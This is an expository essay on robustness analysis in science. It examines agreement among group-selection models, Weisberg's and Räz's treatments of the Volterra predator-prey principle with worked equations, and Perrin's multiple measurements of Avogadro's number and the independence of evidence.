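The migrant pool shows how such a habit can hide an assumption. Biologists routinely assume random mating within a population, and mixing all the migrants looks like the same harmless simplification to someone who thinks of a group as a collection of individuals. Someone who thinks of a group as like an organism, with its own parents and offspring, is more likely to notice that mixing destroys inheritance between groups. Wimsatt added that heuristics can hide each other's errors. For instance, if a modeller has already assumed a single gene with a fixed effect, the model has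 no interactions for mixing to break up.

Wimsatt inferred these habits from the pattern of assumptions, but other causes could have produced the same pattern. Modellers copy from earlier models and choose assumptions that make the mathematics easier. With a migrant pool, for example, they can follow one gene frequency instead of one for each group. Whichever explanation is right, the twelve models deserved less trust than twelve independent results. Recruiting modellers with opposing opinions would not have been enough to prevent the error, since the field already had them. Wade found the problem because an experiment gave a result that no one had expected from the models.

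### Other reasons to think group selection is weak

A biologist can accept all of Wade's criticisms and still doubt that group selection is important. Pseudo-robustness removes a reason for believing a conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false, and some arguments against group selection do not rely on counting models.

Migration between groups makes them more alike while leaving the differences between individuals intact, so in many species individual selection has more variation to act on than group selection does. Groups also tend to last much longer than individuals. If altruists lose 1% relative to selfish individuals in each generation, and groups are replaced every 20 generations, the altruists will have lost about 18% by the time group selection can act. Each round of group selection has to make up that loss before altruism can gain anything.

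Williams held that biologists should explain an adaptation by the simplest adequate form of selection, which in practice means selection at the lowest level. John Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" in 1964 for an alternative to group selection, in which altruism spreads because it benefits relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. Goodnight replies that kin selection is itself a form of selection at several levels, with relatedness as one of several things that can make groups differ. If that is right, some of the people who call group selection weak and some who call it strong disagree only about how to describe what happens.

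Later models have produced different results. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) identifies realistic conditions under which initially rare altruism can spread even when group members are only modestly related. This contradicts the common view that group selection can prevail only when relatedness is high. It also supports Wade's diagnosis, since the earlier agreement would not have broken down so easily if it had reflected a general fact about evolution.

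But the new result also comes from a model. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a defence of group selection, criticizes the models used to reject the theory as little more than sketches, and adds that a model of this kind can show only what can happen given its assumptions. That also applies to models in which altruism prevails. To find out whether group selection matters in a particular species, a biologist would need to know, among other things, whether the founders of each new group come from one old group or many.

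## Predator and prey models and the Volterra principle

According to the Volterra principle, something that kills both a predator and its prey tends to leave more prey and fewer predators. A farmer who sprays a field with a poison that kills both an insect pest and the beetles that eat it may therefore end up with more of the pest. In 2006 Weisberg used the principle to answer Orzack and Sober's objection that agreement among false models is no evidence. The principle is a more favourable case for robustness analysis than group selection, because ecologists can identify which shared assumptions produce the agreement.

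The principle began as an explanation of fishery statistics, as Räz (2017) recounts in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and predatory fish became more common relative to their prey. When fishing returned to its pre-war level, the ratio shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra built a model to explain the change, and Alfred Lotka independently analysed the same equations.

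### The equations

Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The Lotka-Volterra model is:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a population changes. The terms on the right are:

- rV is the growth of the prey population when there are no predators, with r the growth per animal.
- aVP is the number of prey that predators capture per unit of time.
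- abVP is the number of predators born. Each captured animal lets the predators produce b young.
- mP is the number of predators that die, with m their death rate.

In NIMBioS's teaching module *Predator-Prey Dynamics*, the capture term, which represents prey lost to predators, is likewise proportional to the product of the two populations. Twice as many predators capture twice as many prey, as they would if the animals met at random.

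The populations are in equilibrium when neither is changing. Setting dV/dt to zero and dividing by V gives r = aP. Setting dP/dt to zero and dividing by P gives abV = m. The equilibrium populations are therefore:

V* = m/(ab)

P* = r/a

Oddly, the number of prey depends on how fast the predators die, not on how fast the prey breed. This is because the predator population holds steady only when each predator catches just enough prey to replace itself. If the prey bred faster, the predators would eat the extra prey and multiply until the prey stopped increasing.

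The populations in this model usually repeat the same cycle forever instead of settling at the equilibrium. Predators increase after prey become plentiful, and prey recover after predators starve. But the average populations over a cycle equal the equilibrium values. The prey grow at the rate r − aP per animal, and since they return to the same number after each cycle, this rate must average zero. The average of P is therefore r/a, and by the same argument for predators, the average of V is m/(ab).

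### What a poison does

Suppose a poison kills both species at an extra rate d. The growth rate of the prey falls from r to r − d, and the death rate of the predators rises from m to m + d. As long as d is smaller than r, the new equilibrium is:

V* = (m + d)/(ab)

P* = (r − d)/a

The poison therefore raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators. For example, let r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5. Without poison there are 0.5/0.05 = 10 prey and 1/0.1 = 10 predators. A poison with d = 0.2 changes this to 0.7/0.05 = 14 prey and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators.

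Killing only the prey at this rate would result in long-run averages of 10 prey and 8 predators, so even a poison that spares the predators does not reduce the average number of pests. Killing only the predators would result in averages of 14 prey and 10 predators. Spraying once may well reduce the number of pests in the short term.

Fishing has the same effect as the poison if it removes a constant share of both predators and prey. The war reduced fishing and therefore d, which should have made predators more common relative to prey. The statistics showed that this happened.

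### Weisberg's four steps

The Lotka-Volterra model is plainly false. Its prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators, and its predators never get full. Some of its results depend on these idealizations. For instance, the endless cycles disappear as soon as a modeller adds even slight crowding among the prey. Weisberg wanted to know whether the result about poison was equally fragile. He described robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps:

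1. Examine a varied group of models to see whether they share a result, which he calls the robust property.
2. Look for the structure that the models have in common and that produces the result.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a description of real things, such as predators catching prey.
4. Change the situation slightly in various ways to learn what would break the link between the structure and the result.

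The procedure leads to the robust theorem, a conditional statement that if a certain causal structure is present and other things are equal, a certain result will occur.

For the first step, Weisberg made two additions to the basic model. One limits the growth of the prey by replacing rV with rV(1 − V/K), where K is the largest prey population the environment can support. The other limits how much a predator can eat. Each predator captures c(1 − e^(−aV/c)) prey per unit of time instead of aV. The new rate is close to aV when prey are scarce but never exceeds c. With a = 0.1 and c = 4, a predator surrounded by 100 prey captures about 3.7 per unit of time instead of 10.

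The table shows the effect of the same poison on all three models, with K = 50 and c = 4. With these values, both extended models settle at their equilibrium.

| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after poison |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 |
| Limited prey growth | 10 → 14 | 8 → 5.2 |
| Limited prey growth and limited appetite | 11.5 → 17.2 | 8.9 → 5.6 |

Weisberg took the common structure from an ecology textbook by Jonathan Roughgarden. According to Roughgarden, the principle holds when the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Weisberg's robust theorem is that if this condition is met, and other things are equal, a general pesticide will increase the number of prey and decrease the number of predators.

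In each model, Weisberg calculated the ratio of predators to prey and showed that the pesticide lowers it. This is weaker than showing that the number of prey rises, because the ratio can also fall when there are fewer prey and far fewer predators. The difference does not appear in his three models, where the number of prey at equilibrium does rise.

### One model in place of several

Räz showed that Weisberg's models are all special cases of a more general model that the biologist Georgy Gause proposed in 1934. Gause's model leaves the exact equations for growth and capture open. Räz assumed only that the prey population's growth rate per animal never rises as prey become more numerous, and that each predator captures more when there are more prey. From these assumptions he proved that the poison always lowers the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium.

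The reason is fairly simple. At equilibrium, the prey that are added equal the prey that are captured, so:

P/V = growth per prey animal / captures per predator

A poison raises the number of prey, because predators that die faster must each catch more prey to replace themselves, and they can do so only if there are more prey. It also lowers the number of predators, because it kills prey directly and because the prey are now more crowded. The ratio of predators to prey therefore has to fall.

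Räz concluded that Weisberg's models are not independent, because their agreement results from their belonging to one type. This is a good reason to prefer the general proof to a count of agreeing models, since the proof identifies the assumptions from which the Volterra principle follows.

In the group selection models, a result could survive the removal of any one idealization because the others still produced it. Deriving the result from a single general model that has none of the suspect idealizations also rules out this possibility.

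Räz's proof is about the equilibrium, but when predators have limited appetites, the populations can cycle permanently around an equilibrium that they never reach. In the basic model, the average over a cycle equals the equilibrium because captures per predator are proportional to the number of prey. Limited appetites break this proportionality, so a modeller knows that the average catch per predator must rise but can't infer the average number of prey from it. Räz points out that Weisberg gave no argument to fill this gap.

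### Simulating individual animals

All of these models are pairs of differential equations, so comparing them cannot show whether the result depends on using such equations. As Justus (2014) explains in *Methodological Individualism in Ecology*, equations for whole populations leave out each animal's location and the differences between animals of the same species. An individual-based model represents every animal separately. It can have thousands of variables, and ecologists usually have to run it on a computer because they cannot solve it on paper.

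In 2008, Weisberg and Reisman tested the Volterra principle in two individual-based models. One of their simulation files adds a poison to a wolf and sheep model that comes with NetLogo, a program for building such simulations. In the simplest version of that model, a wolf loses energy at each step, regains some by eating a sheep, and dies if it runs out. Every animal has a fixed chance of reproducing at each step.

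Their first attempt failed because one or both species went extinct whatever parameters they chose. Adding a limit on population growth allowed the species to coexist, and the principle then held. NetLogo's own model is similarly unstable with only wolves and sheep, but generally stable once the sheep have to eat grass that takes time to regrow.

Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, object that this was not a test of the principle. When the first simulation did not produce the expected result, Weisberg and Reisman discarded it and kept the principle. Houkes and Vaesen argue that reproducing the principle had become a design requirement for the new model, and that a model built to give a result cannot count as evidence for it.

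The objection is partly right. Weisberg and Reisman had a good reason to look for a model in which both species survive, since a claim about how a poison changes two populations does not apply when one of them is gone. Even in that model, the poison could have reduced the prey, so the result was not guaranteed. But their result applies only to systems in which predators and prey persist together. The extinctions were also informative, because differential equations allow a population to shrink to a hundredth of a wolf and then recover. As NetLogo's documentation notes, they therefore underestimate how often small populations die out. Spraying a small field, for example, might eliminate the beetles altogether.

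By 2008 the principle had been found to hold under changes to the basic model's parameter values, its biological assumptions and the kind of mathematics used. Weisberg and Reisman also gave it a new condition, negative coupling, which a system meets if increasing the predators decreases the prey and increasing the prey increases the predators. They claimed that in any negatively coupled system of two species, other things being equal, a poison that harms both will increase the prey and decrease the predators.

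### When more predators do not catch more prey

In all of Weisberg's equations, doubling the number of predators doubles the number of prey captured. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose instead that the total catch is the same however many predators there are. In some places, for example, a certain fraction of the prey might fail to find a burrow each night, and predators might catch nearly all of them. An additional predator would then only take a share of the same catch.

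If total captures are aV, and the growth of the prey is limited, the equations become:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − aV

dP/dt = abV − mP

These equations cannot be right when predators are very rare, because prey would still be captured with no predators to capture them. They are an approximation for places with plenty of predators. The equilibrium is V* = K(1 − a/r) and P* = abV*/m. A poison that kills both species at rate d changes it to:

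V* = K(1 − (a + d)/r)

P* = abV*/(m + d)

With r = 1, a = 0.4, K = 100, b = 0.5, m = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the poison reduces the prey from 60 to 50 and the predators from 60 to about 33. In the basic model, the poison helps the prey by reducing the number of predators. Here fewer predators still catch the same share of the prey, so their decline doesn't offset the poison's harm to the prey.

The ratio of predators to prey still falls, from 1 to about 0.67. In general it changes from ab/m to ab/(m + d), so any poison that leaves some prey alive lowers it. A general poison therefore still reduces predators relative to prey, but the claim that matters to a farmer, that it increases the number of prey, does not hold.

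Ecologists have seriously considered models like this one. In 1989 Arditi and Ginzburg proposed that captures per predator depend on the number of prey per predator, because predators interfere with each other. The equations above are the simplest case, with aV/P captures per predator. Räz described these models as hotly debated and left open whether the Volterra principle extends to them. The ratio form of the principle does extend to them, provided that both species persist and each predator catches more when there are more prey per predator. Predators that die faster must each catch more to replace themselves, which requires more prey per predator.

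Weisberg and Reisman could reply that a system with a fixed catch is not negatively coupled, since adding predators has no effect on the prey. But a milder change also causes trouble. Suppose that predators interfere with each other only partly, so that four times as many predators catch twice as many prey. Total captures are then aV√P:

dV/dt = rV − aV√P

dP/dt = abV√P − mP

This system is negatively coupled, because more predators catch more prey. The populations settle at the equilibrium V* = rm/(a²b) and P* = (r/a)². With r = 0.4, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.6, there are 48 prey and 16 predators. A poison with d = 0.1 leaves 42 prey and 9 predators. The ratio of predators to prey falls again, but the number of prey also falls. The 2008 version of the principle is therefore false as stated, unless "other things being equal" excludes predators that interfere with each other.

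Whether the prey rise or fall in this model depends on the product rm. The poison lowers the prey's growth rate by a quarter but raises the predators' death rate by only a sixth, so rm falls and the prey decline. If r were 1 and m were 0.5, as in the earlier example, the same poison would increase the prey slightly.

Räz also rejected the 2008 version, for a different reason. Negative coupling concerns only how the two species affect each other, so it allows the prey population to grow faster per animal as it gets larger. If this growth rate rises steeply enough with the number of prey, the poison can raise the ratio of predators to prey. Räz adds that this can happen at a stable equilibrium, meaning one to which the populations return after a small disturbance. His own condition for stability limits this objection, because it implies that growth per prey animal, divided by captures per predator,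 falls as prey increase. A small enough dose of poison therefore lowers the ratio of predators to prey at every stable equilibrium in his model, and only a larger dose could raise it.

### What the conditional claim assumes

These counterexamples don't refute Weisberg's 2006 version of the theorem, which applies only when the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Neither model meets this condition. With a fixed catch, the predators' death rate has no effect on the number of prey. With partial interference, the number of prey depends just as much on the prey's own growth rate.

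But the theorem is safe partly because its condition comes close to restating its conclusion. If the number of prey depends mostly on how fast the predators die, and rises when they die faster, then it is hardly surprising that killing predators faster increases the prey. Negative coupling is more informative and easier to check in the field, but it is not sufficient. A useful theorem would need a condition that an ecologist can check without already knowing what the poison will do. One candidate is that captures are proportional to the number of predators, as they are in Räz's model.

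The conditional form answers part of Orzack and Sober's objection. Like Levins, Weisberg claims only that the models help identify a statement of the form "if C, then R", which can be true even though every model used to find it is false.

To apply a theorem about equations to real animals, Weisberg relies on what he calls "low-level confirmation", which is evidence that a mathematical framework can represent a certain kind of system. A biologist who has watched a population follow the logistic equation for 20 generations can't be sure that it will continue to do so, but she can be nearly sure that if it does, the equation will continue to predict its size. Weisberg thinks ecologists have similar grounds for trusting pairs of differential equations to represent two interacting species, and that they may therefore treat the consequences of such equations as true of any system the equations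 describe. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, he still held in 2013 that robustness analysis does not confirm a theorem by itself, although it may play a role when combined with low-level confirmation.

Houkes and Vaesen point out that it is unclear what this evidence is supposed to confirm. If it supports differential equations in general, it supports aVP and aV equally, because a modeller can write either into a pair of differential equations. If it supports the Lotka-Volterra models in particular, that earlier evidence already supports the shared assumption about captures, and comparing the models adds no further support. If it supports one individual model, there is little reason to compare that model with others.

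They compare this with a set of physics models that all describe weights joined by springs and sliding on a frictionless surface. Even if the models agreed on some result whatever the stiffness of the springs, this would not make it any more likely that a real surface has no friction.

Their main example is a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations for competitors that some researchers have used to describe how new technologies replace old ones, as ballpoint pens replaced fountain pens. In 1995, Saviotti and Mani found in simulations that when competition is strong, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive, and this held for a range of growth rates. But people may also adopt a product because their friends have it, and varying the growth rates in a model of competition does not test that explanation. The mathematics is much the same as in ecology, yet few people would conclude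 from the simulations that competition is what drives technological change.

This conflicts with Weisberg's claim that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the common structure, a real system very likely contains it too. That claim seems wrong, because modellers put the structure in the models and would have done so whether or not real predators behave that way. It would be reasonable if the modellers had chosen the structure because of separate observations of many species, but then the observations would be the evidence. A similar dispute exists in economics, where Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend replacing one unrealistic assumption with another.

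### Evidence from real predators and prey

The Adriatic statistics cannot show whether the models' shared assumption, that more predators catch more prey, is true. They measure the ratio of predators to prey, which falls under heavier fishing whether or not the assumption holds. The statistician Egon Pearson also disputed the statistics themselves in 1927.

The Adriatic also has many more than two species. Volterra extended his principle to larger communities, but he had to assume equal numbers of predator and prey species and exclude any species that was both, such as a fish that eats smaller fish and is eaten by larger ones.

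Evidence from pest control is more useful because it concerns the number of prey. Growers in California controlled a scale insect by releasing the vedalia beetle, which eats it. In 1946 the pest returned in large numbers. Biology Pages connects this with the first use of the insecticide DDT in the groves, which killed the beetles as well as pest insects. The growers regained control only after they changed how they sprayed and brought the beetles back.

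This is good evidence that the beetles were controlling the pest, but weaker evidence for the Volterra principle. DDT may have killed a much larger share of the beetles than of the scale insects, and almost any model implies that a pest will increase when its main predator nearly disappears. The principle is more surprising because it implies that prey increase even when the poison kills prey and predators at the same rate.

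An ecologist could learn more by killing the two species separately. The table shows what the basic model and the model with a fixed catch predict, using the same numbers as before.

| Poison kills | Basic model: prey | Basic model: predators | Fixed catch: prey | Fixed catch: predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Only prey | 10 | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Only predators | 14 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
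| Both | 14 | 8 | 50 | 33 |

If removing some of the predators has no effect on the prey, the basic model's assumption that predators limit prey is wrong for that system. If the prey increase, predators limit them, but partial interference is still possible. To test for that, an ecologist could put different numbers of beetles on enclosed branches, each holding the same number of scale insects, and count how many the beetles eat. If captures double when the beetles double, the term aVP is about right over that range. If captures rise more slowly, the number of prey could rise or fall after spraying.

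The Volterra principle is about average populations, so the field trial would also have to run long enough for the populations to reach a new average. In its notes on biological control, UC Riverside distinguishes suppressing a pest, which can be as simple as killing more of it, from regulating it around a new, lower level. Counts from a few weeks after spraying would only show whether the poison suppressed the pest.

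Finally, the ecologist would need to check that the poison only kills. If it also made the surviving beetles slower hunters, it would reduce a. In the basic model, reducing a raises both the number of prey, V* = m/(ab), and the number of predators, P* = r/a. If this effect were strong enough, spraying could leave more beetles than before, even though the common core was present.

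## Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number

Agreement between measurements is usually better evidence than agreement between models, because measurements depend on nature as well as on the experimenter's assumptions. Philosophers often illustrate this with the French physicist Jean Perrin, who compared values of Avogadro's number calculated from grains floating in water, radioactive decay, the blue of the sky and other phenomena. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, counts thirteen methods in Perrin's comparison.

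### Why chemists could not count molecules

In 1808 John Dalton explained the fixed proportions in which elements combine by supposing that they consist of atoms. Chemists later worked out how heavy molecules are relative to one another. A molecule of water, for example, weighs 18 times as much as an atom of hydrogen. But this ratio would be the same whether a glass of water held a million molecules or ten trillion trillion.

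Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance. A gram-molecule of water is 18 grams, so one water molecule has a mass of 18 grams divided by N.

The theory had other problems, as van Fraassen (2008) recounts in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*. The kinetic theory explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules. If the molecules of a gas are smooth, hard spheres, the theory implies that heating the gas by one degree takes 1.67 times as much energy at constant pressure as at constant volume. Experiments gave a ratio of 1.4, and in 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

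### Five ways to find N

Perrin (1910) began *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* by noting that water in a glass looks still and that a dense object dropped into it falls straight down. Very small grains in water, however, jiggle constantly when seen under a microscope. This movement is now called Brownian motion, after the botanist Robert Brown, who studied it in 1827. Perrin attributed it to water molecules hitting the grains, and used the grains to work out Avogadro's number, N.

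Gravity pulls the grains down while the impacts scatter them, so there are many grains near the bottom and fewer higher up. The atmosphere thins out with height for the same reason. At a constant temperature, air becomes half as dense about every 6 kilometres. If the number of grains halves every 43 micrometres, and grains obey the same law as molecules, then a grain weighs about 140 million times as much in water as an average air molecule does in air. Weighing a grain therefore gives the weight of a molecule. The formula is:

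N = RT ln 2 / (wh)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, w the weight of a grain in water, and h the height over which the number of grains halves. According to *Perrin, Einstein, and Avogadro's Number* (2019), Perrin fitted a curve to his counts at different heights, which is equivalent to using h.

Albert Einstein showed in 1905 that N also determines how far the grains wander. If N were smaller, each molecule would be heavier and its impacts would move the grains further. The rate at which grains spread out is RT/(6πηrN), in the form given by eCampusOntario, where η is the viscosity of the liquid and r the radius of a grain. If x is the distance a grain moves along one direction in time t, it follows that:

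average of x² = RTt / (3πηrN)

Einstein thought that if this prediction failed, it would be "a weighty argument" against the kinetic theory, as *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* reports.

Three other methods do not involve grains in water at all:

- When an electric current breaks up a gram-molecule of hydrochloric acid, a fixed quantity of electricity, F, passes through. If each of the N hydrogen ions carries a charge e, then Ne = F, so measuring e gives N.
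- Radium gives off alpha particles, which physicists can count one at a time. Each becomes an atom of helium. If A particles produce a volume v of helium, and a gram-molecule of any gas fills a volume V, then N = AV/v.
- Air molecules scatter sunlight, and blue light more than red, which makes the sky blue. If N were smaller, the same mass of air would consist of fewer and larger molecules, which would scatter more light. The share scattered per metre is 32π³(μ − 1)²V/(3Nλ⁴), where μ is the refractive index of air and λ the wavelength.

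The table works through all five calculations using round modern figures, so it doesn't show how closely the values agreed in Perrin's time.

| Method | Measurement | N |
|---|---|---|
| Heights of grains | A grain that weighs 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water; numbers halve every 43 micrometres | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Wandering of grains | A grain 0.2 micrometres in radius typically moves 8 micrometres in 30 seconds | 6.1 × 10²³ |
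| Electric charge | 96,500 coulombs per gram-molecule; 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs per ion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Radium | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ alpha particles and 0.17 cubic centimetres of helium per gram per year | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| Blue of the sky | Clean air scatters 1.2% of green light per kilometre | 5.8 × 10²³ |

### Why the agreement persuaded people

If matter were continuous, N would not be the number of anything, and there would be no reason for calculations about radium and the sky to give the same value. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that the agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms" (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*).

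A rough calculation shows why this is appealing. Suppose there are no molecules, and each of thirteen methods is equally likely to give a value in any of ten ranges. The chance that the other twelve values all fall in the same range as the first is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had long held that the facts of chemistry implied nothing about an underlying structure of matter. Perrin's experiments changed his mind, according to *Perrin's Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro's Constant'* (2020). When Perrin received the Nobel Prize in 1926, the presentation speech credited him with ending the long struggle over whether molecules exist.

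### Van Fraassen's dissent

Van Fraassen thinks this story misdescribes what Perrin achieved. He points out that Perrin assumed from the start that molecules exist and did not set out to show it. Perrin also worked with a model in which molecules are perfectly hard, elastic spheres, although research on atoms had already contradicted it. Perrin's opponents also believed in unobservable things. Some held that energy was the basic reality and gave it a hidden structure, so they can't have objected to atoms merely because nobody could see them.

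In van Fraassen's view, the kinetic theory lacked a connection between its quantities and measurement. He takes two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Every quantity in a theory must be calculable from measurements, and different ways of calculating it must give the same value. Scientists may use the theory itself in these calculations. For example, if two weights hang over a pulley and the heavier one falls at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, its mass is 1.5 times that of the other. This follows only if Newton's laws hold, so the experiment counts as a measurement of mass only for someone who accepts those laws.

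Perrin's methods likewise measure N only if the kinetic theory applies to the grains, the radium and the air. Perrin himself observed that two formulas for N can be combined to eliminate it. With the formulas for grains and radium, the result is:

RT ln 2 / (wh) = AV / v

This equation connects the heights of grains with the amount of helium from radium, and nothing in it refers to a number of molecules. Van Fraassen concludes that Perrin made the kinetic theory fully testable and showed that physics should continue with it instead of a rival. He finds it rather strange to read this as evidence that molecules are real.

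Van Fraassen is right that the agreement cannot support everything Perrin assumed. The calculation from radium would work equally well if molecules were soft, so its agreement with the others is no reason to think they are hard. But his argument is less convincing against the claim that molecules exist. The combined equation could hold without them, but someone who denied their existence would have had no reason to expect it to. Van Fraassen stresses that the measurements could have disagreed. This had happened in the 1820s, when the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not get consistent atomic weights from them. Dumas later said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science.

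### What Perrin's methods shared

An error in a quantity that two methods share can still make their results disagree. Both of Perrin's calculations with grains use the grain's radius, but the weight of a grain depends on r³, while its wandering depends on r. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 5%, the heights would have given a value of N about 14% too low and the wandering a value about 5% too low. A large enough error in the radius would therefore have made the two values noticeably different.

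Einstein suspected an error of this kind. He noticed that Perrin's experimental value of N differed from the one Max Planck had calculated from the radiation of hot bodies. He thought Perrin might have got the size of the grains wrong, and asked him to check it with further experiments.

A more serious problem is Perrin's assumption that a grain behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion as a real one. Perrin admitted that he could not assert this "without hesitation" but thought it plausible enough to try. Einstein's formula rests on the same assumption. If grains had half the energy of molecules, they would gather closer to the bottom and wander less, and both methods would agree on a value of N twice the true one.

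Experiments on the heights and wandering of grains could not reveal this error, however many were done, but the methods that use radium and electric charge could, because neither assumes anything about the energy of grains. The variety of Perrin's methods therefore matters more than their number. To produce the same wrong value with every method, an error would have to distort the results from Brownian motion, electrolysis, radioactivity and the scattering of light by the same factor.

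The experimenters could still have been a common source of error. Perrin already had a value of N when he began testing Einstein's formula, and a physicist who expects a particular value may look harder for mistakes when a result differs from it.

### Different physics and separate errors

Many philosophers have looked for independence in the physical basis of the methods. Salmon emphasized how many different substances and phenomena Perrin's comparison involved, and Ian Hacking argued that different kinds of microscope are trustworthy together because they rely on unrelated parts of physics. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, which methods have if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories.

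In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a structure inside bacteria and named it the mesosome. They studied it in several species and tried to find out what it did. Most later concluded that it was an artefact, partly because of new ways of preserving bacteria. The two kinds of microscope used different physics, but the evidence from both relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

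Something similar happened in 1944, when Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and the effects of enzymes. But all six shared a weakness, because they depended on samples that had been isolated and purified in the same way. Critics replied that the samples could contain up to 5% protein without the chemical tests detecting it, and that the protein might be responsible. Biologists now accept that Avery's group was basically right.

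Results from methods with nothing physical in common can also each support a hypothesis but together count against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who thinks there is a 50% chance that a murderer comes from La Jolla, a neighbourhood of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the other suspects for each feature. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

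The detective's analyses of hair and blood use unrelated techniques, so ontic independence does not rule this out. Stegenga and Menon therefore recommend requiring that each piece of evidence support the hypothesis, and that the pieces be probabilistically independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, as with separate witnesses to a bear.

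They point out that scientists can seldom be sure the condition holds. Even when it does, it guarantees only that more evidence gives more support, which is much less than the near-certainty that Salmon's remark about miracles suggests. But they do not ask for methods with no common assumptions, since there probably aren't any. Sharing a very well-confirmed theory, such as the wave theory of light, does little harm.

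### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach thinks that independence is the wrong requirement, and uses the experiments on Brownian motion to show why. Seeing grains jiggle in water makes us more confident that they will jiggle in alcohol, so the two observations are not independent in the simplest sense. Wimsatt's calculation about derivations required separate chances of error, but experiments with pollen and with mineral dust could both mislead for the same reason, such as the way the experimenter suspends the grains. And if molecules do not cause the movement, something about the grains might, and then movement in one kind of pollen would make movement in another more likely.

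Brown's experiments were nevertheless useful because each one ruled out an explanation. He first saw the movement in the pollen of *Clarkia pulchella*, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical. Other kinds of pollen moved too, so the shape of these grains could not be the reason. He then tried minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These also moved, which meant the cause was not a force found only in living things.

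According to Schupbach, a new method adds useful diversity if the favoured explanation strongly predicts that it will give the same result as earlier methods, while some surviving rival strongly predicts that it will not. The methods can be almost identical in other ways, as long as the difference between them helps distinguish the explanations still under consideration.

Suppose a physicist gives the molecular explanation of Brownian motion a 30% chance, a force in living matter 50%, and all other causes 20%. Seeing the motion in another kind of pollen doesn't change these probabilities if all three explanations predict it equally well, but seeing it in mineral dust rules out the living force. If the remaining explanations predict this result equally well, the probability of the molecular one rises to 30/50, or 60%. The increase depends on how plausible the eliminated explanation was, so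 ruling out one that nobody took seriously would raise the probability very little.

This account fits Perrin's measurements of N well. After he had compared the values from the grains' heights and from their wandering, the agreement could still have come from a wrong assumption about the grains' energy. Comparing these values with one obtained from radium tests that explanation, while a third experiment on the same grains might not. The account's main weakness is that researchers can design a test only against rival explanations they have thought of. Nobody would have known to vary how bacteria were prepared without suspecting that the preparation created the mesosomes. Lehtinen also objects that Schupbach's formal version requires near-certainty that the new method will succeed if the favoured explanation is right. This requirement is realistic for small changes in an experiment but not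 when researchers are unsure which assumptions matter.

### The effect of a shared flaw

A simple calculation shows how much a possible shared flaw limits the value of agreement. Suppose several methods all report a result R, and let:

- q be the chance that they share a flaw that makes every one of them report R, whether or not it is true;
- b be the chance that a sound method reports R when R is false, with separate errors for each method.

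Suppose also that a sound method always reports R when R is true. Then if R is true, all n methods are certain to report it. If R is false, they can agree on it in two ways. There is a chance q that the flaw is present, in which case they all report R. Otherwise, with chance 1 − q, the methods are sound and must all make the same mistake, which has probability bⁿ. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

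1 / (q + (1 − q)bⁿ)

As n grows, bⁿ shrinks toward zero and the ratio approaches 1/q, which it never exceeds. The table compares a 10% chance of a shared flaw with a 0% chance, when b is 0.3.

| Methods that agree | Likelihood ratio, q = 0.1 | Likelihood ratio, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 37 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 412 |
| 10 | 10.0 | about 169,000 |

A researcher who starts with a 50% chance that R is true should be about 91% confident after five agreements and still about 91% confident after ten. If a shared flaw were impossible, five agreements would justify 99.8% confidence.

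After the first few methods agree, reducing q is far more useful than raising n. With five methods, halving q to 0.05 raises the ratio from 9.8 to about 19, while adding a sixth method of the same kind raises it only to 9.9. But if the sixth method cannot have the flaw, and has the usual 30% chance of reporting a false R, the ratio rises to about 33. This is because the flaw can then produce complete agreement only if the sixth method makes a separate mistake.

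Staley (2004) describes a related benefit in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*. He distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well a claim about the evidence holds up if some assumption turns out to be wrong. A second test can back up the first, but not if both depend on the same doubtful assumption.

The formula assumes that the flaw either controls every method or has no effect. Many real flaws are less harmful, as the example of the grain's radius shows, because they push different methods toward different answers. q should cover only flaws that would make the methods agree. For Perrin's experiments with grains alone, q might reasonably have been 10%, given his own hesitation about the grains' energy. For the whole set of phenomena, it should have been much lower.

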